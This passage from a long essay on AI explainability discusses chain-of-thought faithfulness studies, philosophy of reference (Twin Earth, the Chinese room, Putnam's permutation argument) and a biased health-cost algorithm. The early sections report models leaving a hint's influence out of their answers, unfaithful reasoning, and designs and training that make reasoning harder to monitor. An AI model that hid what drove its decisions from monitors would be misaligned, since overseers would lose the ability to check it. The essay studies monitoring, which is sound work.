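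| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor row comes largely from two meanings of "acknowledge". The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C on other grounds, the phrase search would count that as acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not. Young compared the automated judges with one another but not with human labels, so neither column is clearly correct.

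DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

Young asked each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. Since answers can vary from run to run, as in the Feynman test, some of the 10,276 answers may have changed to the hinted option by chance. In those cases, the hint didn't cause the change, so a chain of thought that left it out wasn't omitting a reason for the change. Asking each question many times with and without the hint would give a better estimate of the hints' effect.

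The study also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and usually leave out how the model got there. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of what the chain of thought contained.

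Comparable figures for the leading commercial models of 2026 are harder to find. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. According to Anthropic's scores, unfaithful reasoning persisted but was becoming less common in its more powerful models. OpenAI also published faithfulness tests, while Google DeepMind did not systematically include them in its safety reports. None of the three published a full set of tests, and their methods differed too much to compare the results directly.

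### When an omission is unfaithful

In the hint experiment, a chain of thought counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning it. The paper also points out that mentioning the hint is little evidence of faithfulness, since a model can repeat a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

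The objection is a good one. Suppose the professor's opinion makes the model consider answer C more carefully, and it then finds an argument that leads it to choose C. The text contains the reason that produced the answer but leaves out what drew the model's attention to it. Every explanation stops somewhere, as Clancey found with tetracycline, and no chain of thought could list everything in the prompt that affected it.

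Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking the argument for C needs only the argument, but an auditor who wants to know whether customers' complaints affect refunds needs to know about the complaint note. A chain of thought that discusses only dates and fares would mislead the auditor, even if everything in it were accurate. A study that Young cites suggests that models may acknowledge some influences more often than others. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

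Other tests check whether the model uses the text at all. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them, then checked whether the answer changed. An engineer could test the refund agent by changing "applied on 10 March, after travel" to "applied on 1 March, before travel" and letting the model continue. If it still refused, the sentence about the date probably did not cause the refusal. Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of the text on the answer varied a good deal from task to task.

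Each test detects a different way that a chain of thought can be unfaithful. Hints can reveal that the model wrote a justification for an answer it had already reached. Cutting or altering the text shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the text shows whether the answer depends on its ordinary meaning, since a paraphrase should then work equally well. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers publish results from all of these tests instead of a single score.

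### Tasks that need written reasoning

The strongest reason to think that written reasoning is informative comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information in a transformer moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can move from a later layer back to an earlier one only when the model writes a token and then reads it as new input.

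The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can perform one after another without writing. If each layer could do one step, a model with 60 layers could do at most 60 in a row before it had to write down an intermediate result. For a long enough chain of steps, the model has to use its own text as working memory, much as a person multiplying two large numbers needs paper. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human writing and by default use words roughly as people do, so a reader can usually understand what they write.

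The argument shows that some of the reasoning for a hard task passes through the text, but not that all of it does, or that the visible part includes what a reader most wants to find. It also gives little assurance about easy tasks. Comparing two dates with a refund policy takes few steps, and a model could do it entirely in its activations, just as Claude answered the question about the spider's legs without writing "spider". Models often write out their reasoning on such tasks anyway, but the tasks don't require it, so a reader is relying on the model's habit of doing so.

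This distinction helps explain why low scores in the hint experiment don't refute the argument. Taking an answer from a hint requires almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues similarly criticize existing faithfulness tests for mostly using simple questions and not separating what a model must write from what it tends to write. A good result on hard problems also wouldn't show that the refund agent's explanations are reliable, because the refund decision, like many decisions that affect individual people, requires much less reasoning than a long mathematical proof.

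OpenAI's monitorability evaluations directly measure how much reading a model's chain of thought helps detect a given kind of behaviour. One AI monitor gets only the agent's actions, another gets only the chain of thought, and a third gets everything. The measure is how much detection improves when the chain of thought is added. In the refund case, the first monitor would have only three reads followed by an approval, while the second might find a sentence about the complaint note. OpenAI introduced the suite with 13 evaluations in 24 environments and reported that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has included such comparisons in its reports on new models since GPT-5.4 Thinking.

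These results support using written reasoning as evidence, but only for the behaviours and models tested. Developers also run most of the tests themselves on private set-ups, so outsiders have difficulty repeating them.

Training can change how informative a model's chain of thought is. Developers often reward a model only for a correct final answer, which puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good or stay readable. Earlier research found that models trained this way can drift from ordinary English. If developers reward the chain of thought itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, it may become a worse guide to how the model decides. Suppose the airline trained its agent to cite the policy page in every chain of thought. The citation would then appear whether or not the page had affected the decision.

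Training only a model's final answers to please people may also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues think that training on the chain of thought might sometimes make models reason more safely, and that developers should weigh this possible benefit against the loss of information.

A different design could weaken the argument from necessity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more steps before it writes a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several of the safety researchers Fortune consulted worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September, acknowledges that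 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What providers show to users

Most users of commercial models never see the text that these experiments study. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, developers can receive a summary of Claude's reasoning or no reasoning text, but no setting returns the original. The newest models return none by default. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

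OpenAI similarly shows users only a summary of the reasoning from its models o3 and o4-mini, "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. OpenAI's hosted models do not provide the original reasoning, but its open-weight model gpt-oss does. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, also from OpenAI, tells developers how to return it.

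Anthropic says that showing summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text prevents misuse. Davies and Bearman mention two more specific concerns among developers: competitors could use the full text to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues raise another possible drawback of showing the full text to everyone. A company that expected complaints or lawsuits over its model's reasoning would be under pressure to train the model to make that reasoning look safe, which might make the text less informative. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing it.

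Anthropic's guide states that a summary preserves the key ideas of the reasoning, but a user who has only the summary cannot check this. This hardly matters if the user only needs a correct answer and can verify it. In the guide's example, the task is to find the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462, and the summary gives three lines of arithmetic that end in 21. Anyone can check those lines and know that 21 is right, whether or not the model used them. It matters more if a customer wants to know what influenced an agent's refund decision, because checking the dates and the policy would not show whether a complaint note played a part.

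Some outsiders get the original text. In a pilot assessment of risks from leading models, developers gave METR access to their internal models and unedited chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may allow such access when a particular safety question warrants it. An airline that rents its model normally has no such agreement. If the airline uses Claude, its execution trace could hold the summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt but the airline cannot. If a customer contested a refusal, the airline could produce the summary but could not check it against the full reasoning.

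## Whether inspecting a system can settle what its symbols mean

An airline could have its agent's full reasoning, a complete trace and a readable store, and still not know whether "travel completed" means that the customer flew. Anyone reading these records has to distinguish two relations that Smith (1982) describes in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*. A symbol's declarative import is its relation to what it stands for in the world. Its procedural consequence is its relation to the machine's other internal states, which covers everything that happens inside the machine when it processes the symbol.

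His example is a line of LISP that stores one number in a variable called A and adds another number to it. With 2 stored and 1 added, the line is

(+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A))

When the machine runs this line, it returns the numeral "3" and sets A to the numeral "2". An engineer could log both of these procedural consequences. The line also designates the number three, which is its declarative import. A memory can hold a numeral, which is a mark, but not a number, so no log of the machine's states could contain the number three.

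Smith thinks a full account has to cover declarative import (what the symbols designate) and procedural consequence (what the machine does with them) together. What A stands for in a later line depends on whether this line has already run, so nobody can work out what the symbols designate without considering what the machine does. But he notes wide agreement that procedural consequence does not uniquely determine declarative import. Similarly, a formal system in logic usually fits other interpretations besides the intended one.

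He also points out that program code often refers to the world only indirectly. In a finance program, the stored data stand for people and money, but the terms in the program stand for the stored data. Someone who reads an instruction to subtract 5 from a stock record therefore learns what will happen to the record, but not whether five items have left the shelf.

### Two rooms with the same record

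Suppose a hospital installs the same stock-control program in its pharmacy and in a training room. In the pharmacy, a nurse takes out five vials of insulin and scans them, and a stored value falls from 40 to 35. In the training room, a student does the same with five practice vials of water that carry copied barcodes, and the stored value there also falls from 40 to 35. The software, data and traces are identical, including the times of the scans. An inspector who had both sets of data and both traces, but did not know which room each came from, could not tell a ward whether there was enough insulin for the night.

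The argument behind this example has three premises. A store and a trace determine only how a system's internal states relate to one another. Two systems can share all of those relations while their symbols stand for different things. Some questions users ask are about what the symbols stand for. If all three premises are true, the store and the trace cannot answer those questions on their own.

A real trace might include a user name such as "student-07" or a setting such as "mode = training", which would distinguish the two installations. But the setting is another stored symbol. If a technician copied the training installation to the pharmacy and forgot to change it, the pharmacy's own records would be marked as practice. An inspector who relies on the setting is also relying on the hospital to set it correctly, and that knowledge comes from outside the record. A trace therefore doesn't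 determine what is in the fridge, though it can be excellent evidence for someone who knows how the hospital works.

One objection to the claim that two systems can match internally and differ in what they are about is that the case is artificial, because real installations drift apart. The pharmacy will receive a delivery on Thursday and the training room probably won't, so the two values will soon differ. Differences in the world do tend to reach the records eventually, but a difference between the records would not show which of them was about insulin, and an instructor could simulate a delivery too. A more serious objection is that 35 means the same thing in both rooms, namely the number of vials in whatever stock the program tracks. Chalmers's idea of narrow content, discussed below, develops this objection.

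Many questions don't depend on what the symbols stand for. If a pharmacist asks why the program sent a low-stock alert, the answer may be that the limit is 36 and the value fell to 35. The trace contains this answer, and it is correct for either room. Engineers looking for a fault often need nothing else. But the argument requires only that some questions do depend on what the symbols stand for, and the ward's question clearly does.

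The symbols can still have meaning, and a pharmacist can find out what they stand for by opening the fridge and counting. A programmer could have added the missing reason behind MYCIN's tetracycline rule to the store, but no such addition would settle what these symbols mean. If someone added "These are real vials" to the program's data, the sentence would appear in both rooms.

### Twin Earth, the Chinese room, the dictionary and the octopus

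Philosophers made related arguments about people and computers long before language models existed. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, from 1975, is the closest to the vials example. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell it in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. People on Earth use "water" for H₂O and their counterparts use it for XYZ, although they all hold the same beliefs about what they call water.

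In the Twin Earth example, two speakers refer to different things without anyone knowing it. The hospital staff know which room is which, but a complete list of everyone's beliefs on the two planets would not reveal that the word has two referents. This view, that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, is called externalism. Putnam also argued that reference can depend on other people. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", because they defer to people who can.

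In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he puts together replies by following rules that mention only the shapes of the characters. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program, which also works by shape, is not enough for understanding.

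This is a claim about the system itself, and the argument about the vials does not depend on it. A nurse in a windowless office with only the stock program's screen would understand "insulin" and "vial" but still couldn't tell which room the 35 came from. So even if Searle is wrong and a computer can understand language, the ward's question remains open.

Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is the question of how symbols could have a meaning that does not depend on anyone interpreting them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up a string of characters leads the learner only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Unlike Searle, Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, and he thought the problem could be solved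 by combining symbols with neural networks.

The 35 in the stock program refers to insulin because the staff use it to count insulin, so its meaning is borrowed in Harnad's sense. Harnad asks for more than this, but a borrowed meaning is enough for the hospital as long as someone can find out what the staff use the number for.

In a 2020 thought experiment about learning by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and, from patterns in the messages, learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place, and it handles small talk well. But when the person on the other island writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or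 a stick.

The story is a poor guide to what today's language models can write. They give sensible advice about bears because their training text contains so much of it. The question remains whether text alone could teach anyone which things in the world words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish this from their own question, which is whether a model's words refer to things at all, regardless of what the model has learned about the connection between words and things.

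### Replies that look inside the system

In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport (2002) replies to Searle that relations among symbols are enough for understanding a language. People understand a new thing by matching it with something they already understand. They must have come to understand that earlier thing too, and the chain cannot go back forever. Rapaport argues that it ends in a set of symbols that a person understands simply by knowing how to use them, as people do with the language they think in.

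His model is Cassie, a simulated agent whose knowledge is a network of linked nodes. Cassie's node for "round" gets its meaning from its place in the network, for example from a link to the belief that round things have curved surfaces. A node with more links has more meaning. By contrast, a patient can carry a message from a doctor to a dentist without understanding it, because the patient can't link it to anything they know.

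This is a strong reply to the Chinese room. It plausibly explains why a large, connected store seems to contain more meaning than a single counter, and why someone might understand a subject they have only read about. But Rapaport accepts that Cassie cannot deal alone with the relation between her word "round" and an actual round object. Another agent, Oscar, could state what the word picks out, though he would have to use his own representation of the object. Rapaport considers this outside perspective unnecessary for explaining how a mind works, but he makes an exception for checking whether its thoughts correspond to the world, which is what the ward wants to do.

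Chalmers takes externalism more seriously, because it makes propositional interpretability harder. If an AI system's beliefs depend partly on its surroundings, researchers cannot identify them from its computations alone. His solutions include giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or reporting only narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends on nothing outside the system. He holds that every mental state has narrow content as well as wide content, which depends on the environment. As a compromise, researchers could use outside facts where they are available and descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

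For the stock program, the equivalent would be "the vials in the stock that this program tracks". This description fits both rooms and helps explain why the two programs sent an alert at the same moment. It may be better than a description that mentions insulin for a researcher who wants to predict what a system will do, because it leaves out a difference that doesn't affect the program. Chalmers says, probably rightly, that narrow content may serve many of the purposes of interpretability. It doesn't serve the ward's purpose, because "this program" makes the description refer to a different stock in each room.

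### Meaning that comes from history

According to other replies, the missing connection lies in the history of a word's use. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student called Luke who reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke's only belief about Peano is wrong, but he can still refer to Peano because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name in it would refer to nobody.

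A language model's training text has the same kind of history. Its words come from people who used them to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer, even if the model has never had contact with those things. They imagine a person called Izzy who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate only through text on a screen. Most people would probably accept that Izzy could write about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community as Luke and Izzy do, which might require some minimal intention to use words as others do.

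Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack the intentions needed to give their words meaning. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The owner learned the name from people who used it for the emperor, but does not intend to use it for him, so it no longer refers to him. They also argue that a speaker's intention decides whether "bat" in "a bat is stuck in the window" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In their view, a model aims at most to predict the next token, so its output has no meaning of its own, although people read meaning into it and often learn something true by doing so.

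A model starts with the same vector for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about, but later layers change it according to the surrounding words, so the activations for the animal and the cricket bat can differ. The argument that inspection can't settle what "bat" means because the model encodes both senses identically is therefore weak. Another example is harder to answer. If a community wrote the same texts as English speakers, in a language with the same grammar but completely different meanings, training on those texts would produce the same weights and outputs.

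This is the vials example again, with a language model in place of the stock program. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept it and say the model's words would then refer to whatever that community used them for. The two papers disagree about whether history without intentions is enough for words to refer, but neither claims that the weights alone determine what they refer to.

Inherited reference would also leave the ward's question open. It explains how the word "insulin" on the program's screen can be about insulin in general. But the screens in both rooms inherit that word from the same pharmacists, even though the practice screen doesn't count any insulin.

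Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a network's internal vectors, and not only its words, could be about the world. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", including connection to the senses and to other words, and argue that the important one is referential grounding, in which a representation picks out something in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World (2026)* summarises their two conditions for it. The internal state must carry information about the thing through suitable causal relations, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

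Training could provide such a history. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model towards the preferred ones. If the raters prefer correct answers, this process favours internal states that track how things are and not just how people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that models trained this way are particularly likely to have grounded states. They also allow for some grounding without such training, in limited domains, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models (2023)* reports. On their account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

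They do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what use grounding is without understanding. It is quite useful to someone inspecting a system, who needs to know what the system's states are connected to. Similarly, a driver with two fuel tanks needs to know which one a gauge measures, even though the gauge understands nothing.

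This is probably the best reply to the claim that a network trained on text could not represent anything outside it. It does not weaken the argument about the vials, because the history that gives a state its function is not stored in the weights. Two networks trained on different things could end up with identical weights.

### Adding the sensors and data sources

Extending the inspection beyond the stock program might still not distinguish the nurse's use of it from the student's. The program gets its numbers from a barcode scanner, but the student's copied barcodes produce the same signal as the nurse's. Adding a scale might not help, because a vial of water weighs about as much as a vial of insulin. A camera would show a fridge in one room and a row of desks in the other, unless someone had built a realistic practice pharmacy.

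Searle considered a similar proposal, to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving parts. He answered that the man in the room would only receive more symbols, without knowing they came from a camera. He may be right about understanding, but he underrates the extra sources as evidence. Each one rules out some ways the count could mislead. A copied barcode is enough to fool an inspector who has only the scanner, but if the inspector also has a camera, a scale and the fridge's temperature log, somebody would have to fake consistent readings from all of them.

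Sensors also record only the present. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because of events long before Luke was born, so the enlarged system would have to include the history of the word. It would also have to include other people, because whether "stock" covers an expired vial, or one that a doctor has reserved for a patient, depends on how pharmacists use the word. Chalmers acknowledges that it isn't obvious in advance how an interpreter should describe the relevant surroundings, and that some of the facts may be unknown.

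If the inspector keeps widening the system, it will eventually include the fridge, the vials, the supplier and the pharmacists. The inspector can then answer the ward's question, but only by looking at the insulin, which was never in the store or the trace. There is no natural boundary before this point. In practice, people stop when they have enough evidence to answer their question. For the ward, counting the vials in the fridge is enough. If somebody suspected that the supplier had delivered water, the hospital would have to send a vial to a laboratory.

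### Whether rich structure leaves only one interpretation

A single number could count almost anything, but the possible meanings of a large store of linked statements are much more constrained. Thousands of statements, such as that insulin lowers blood sugar, comes in vials and needs refrigeration, may seem to fit only the real world. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made a similar claim in 1991 about Cyc, a huge database of everyday knowledge. They argued that if someone renamed all its terms G001, G002 and so on, people could use their knowledge of the world to work out the original names. Rapaport quotes this claim with approval.

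A very small structure allows several interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The 1 could stand for a bright light, a high voltage or a true sentence. The choice can even change which operation the circuit performs. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes "and" if a high voltage means "true". If a low voltage means "true", the same circuit computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

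Putnam's permutation argument, from his book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), aims to show that adding structure would not help. Take any interpretation I of a language. It assigns each name a thing and each predicate the set of things that the predicate is true of. Then take a permutation π, a rule that shuffles the things so that each one has exactly one replacement and no two share the same one. A new interpretation I′ applies the shuffle to everything:

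I′(a) = π(I(a))

I′(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)}

The sentence "a is F" is true under I′ if π(I(a)) is in I′(F). This happens exactly when I(a) is in I(F), which is the condition for the sentence to be true under I. Every sentence therefore has the same truth value under I′ as under I.

Suppose π swaps insulin with heparin, a blood thinner that hospitals store at room temperature, and changes nothing else. Under the new interpretation, "insulin" names heparin, and "needs refrigeration" is true of heparin, false of insulin and otherwise unchanged. "Insulin needs refrigeration" is therefore still true. The same holds for statements about relations, such as which drug treats which disease, if π is applied to both the drug and the disease. Adding any number of statements to the store would not rule out the swap, because the swap would reinterpret them too. A swap like this also shows how Hattiangadi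 and Schoubye's imaginary community could write the same texts as English speakers and mean something else.

Many philosophers think the argument must be wrong somewhere, since pharmacists plainly do not mean heparin when they say "insulin". One common objection is that causes fix reference. Pharmacists learned the word through contact with insulin, directly or through other people. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence, "words refer to what causes people to use them", and that the shuffle can reinterpret "causes" as well. David Lewis and others answered, it seems correctly, that he had misread the proposal. It requires the word to have the right causal connection to insulin, not a sentence about causes to come out true, and reinterpreting a sentence cannot change that connection.

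In 1984, Lewis added his own suggestion that some properties are more natural than others and that the right interpretation favours the natural ones. Needing refrigeration is a fairly natural property, unlike the one the shuffle puts in its place, which covers heparin and every cold-stored thing except insulin. Researchers similarly exclude contrived interpretations when they allow only simple maps between a network and an algorithm.

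These objections give good reasons to think that words have definite meanings, but they do not show that structure alone determines those meanings. The causal connection between a word and a drug lies outside the store. Naturalness rules out the swap with heparin, but it does not distinguish between the two rooms, since vials in a fridge and practice vials on a desk are both ordinary things to count. Lenat and Feigenbaum may well be right that people could restore the name "insulin" to G001, but those people would need their knowledge of the world to do it, and they would restore the same name in both rooms.

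### What the label on a feature claims

Suppose the hospital replaces the stock program in both rooms with copies of the same neural network, which reads the scans and writes messages to staff. Researchers find a feature that activates as the count gets low, and label it "insulin running low". When they amplify it, the network writes a message requesting a delivery. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside a network, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for what the pattern represents, its content. The amplification test shows what the vehicle does, but in choosing the label the researchers are making a claim about its content.

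Theories differ on what determines the content of a state. According to Chalmers, theories based on the information a state carries work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on how a system uses a state handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. It may also be unclear whether a feature represents the world or words. A feature that activates on text about low insulin might represent the shortage itself or only text about it. Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures, which is some evidence that it represented more than words.

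If Rapaport is right, the label is a translation. It is correct if the feature plays the same role in the network as the phrase "insulin running low" plays in the researchers' thinking, which they can check by studying the feature's links to other features. The label would then be equally correct in both rooms. On Chalmers's narrow reading, the researchers should replace the label with "the stock this system tracks is running low", and add the word "insulin" only where they know what the system is connected to.

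Mandelkern and Linzen defend the idea that the words a model produces can refer. This gives the label only limited support, because the feature is not a word and nobody in the linguistic community ever used it to talk about insulin. The network's message "insulin is running low" could therefore be about insulin even if the researchers had mislabelled the feature that produced it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, neither the message nor the feature has a meaning of its own. The label would then be the researchers' interpretation, which they could judge only by its usefulness.

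On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the label is correct if the feature carries information about insulin and training selected it for doing so. But suppose the network learned entirely from practice sessions before the hospital copied it to the pharmacy. The feature's function might then be to track practice vials, and the label would be wrong in the pharmacy even while the feature gave accurate warnings about real insulin. The researchers would have to look at the training records to discover this, because the weights and activations would not show it.

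## Why an account of how a decision was made may not justify it

Suppose the airline's agent refuses a refund because the customer applied a week after flying, and nobody disputes what the records refer to. The trace shows that the agent read the booking and the policy page and applied the rule against late requests. These steps explain the refusal, but the customer can accept them all and still ask why the airline has this rule. An answer would justify the refusal by giving the reasons why these steps were the right ones to take.

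The airline might reply that people make more false claims about funerals after they have travelled. This could be wrong, and the airline would need figures on past claims to check. Even if it is right, the customer might think it unfair to make honest mourners pay for other people's fraud. The trace contains neither the figures nor an answer to that objection.

MYCIN's tetracycline rule had a similar gap, but its builders could ask the physicians who supplied the rules for their reasons. When a system learns its rules from data, there may be no person who can explain the reasons for them.

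According to Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. How much an explanation helps with this depends on what is wrong with the rule used to make the decision.

### Readable rules that make no sense

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot work out what it would do with a given input. A credit score that rises by five points for every year in a job is easy to follow, unlike one that rises, falls and rises again as income increases, jumps at certain incomes, and also depends on 300 other variables.

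A nonintuitive model can be easy to follow. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees stayed longer in their jobs if they had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer. A hiring model could contain this as a single rule, which a rejected applicant could check in seconds, but it is much harder to say why installing a browser would be related to staying in a job. The chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that it was the mark of an informed consumer who makes active choices. He may have been right, or he may have given a plausible explanation for a coincidence.

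Simplifying a model or listing its main factors makes it less inscrutable, but doesn't show why a relation in the data exists or whether anyone should rely on it. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually answer these questions by intuition, often without noticing. They read the rule and ask whether it makes sense.

An account of how a model makes predictions sometimes works very well for judging whether to rely on them. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma watched their breathing and went to hospital early, then received faster and more intensive treatment because doctors considered them high-risk. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that a hospital should not use the model to send such patients home.

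In another well-known case, researchers used LIME on a network that distinguished wolves from huskies and found that it relied mainly on snow in the background. People find this convincing because wolves plausibly live in snowier places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been pictured with snow and had to look it up, which suggests that the explanation would have been just as convincing if the snow had appeared with the other animal.

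Intuition helps much less when a relation is merely strange. If the pneumonia model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would have had no obvious reason to accept or reject the link. When nobody knows whether such a relation is sound, computer scientists tend to keep it unless it is clearly wrong. Some legal scholars would forbid it unless someone can explain it, at least where it disadvantages a protected group. Requiring models to use only causal relations would not remove the difficulty, because the causes of human behaviour can be as surprising as any correlation.

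### An algorithm that measured need by cost

A 2019 study shows how a rule can look sensible and still be a bad one to use. Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They use commercial software to choose the patients, and the industry estimates that it applies such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these tools. They had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it learned to predict and the patients' later health records.

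The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill in both groups. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

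The algorithm did not use race as an input. It had learned to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. The researchers' test for bias compares the average outcome of Black and white patients who have the same score:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here R is the risk score, W and B stand for white and Black patients, and E is the average of the outcome Y. If Y is cost, the two sides are roughly equal. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. If Y is the number of chronic conditions, used here as a measure of need, the sides are clearly unequal, so the scores pass the test for cost but not for need.

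Someone with the algorithm's full specification could have seen that it predicted total medical spending from inputs such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. With insurance data, they could also have confirmed that the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. These facts would not have revealed the gap in illness. To find it, the researchers had to link the scores to diagnoses and laboratory results.

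Understanding the gap also required knowing how health spending arises, which a formula that predicts cost from insurance claims does not show. Spending reflects the care people receive, which can be less than they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point out that poorer people may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off from work and child care. They also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

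The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way but with different targets. The table describes the patients that each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the algorithm predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
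| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have ruled any of them out. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

The manufacturer, contacted by the researchers, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

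Doctors' judgement had done little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the programme enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if it had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each level of score.

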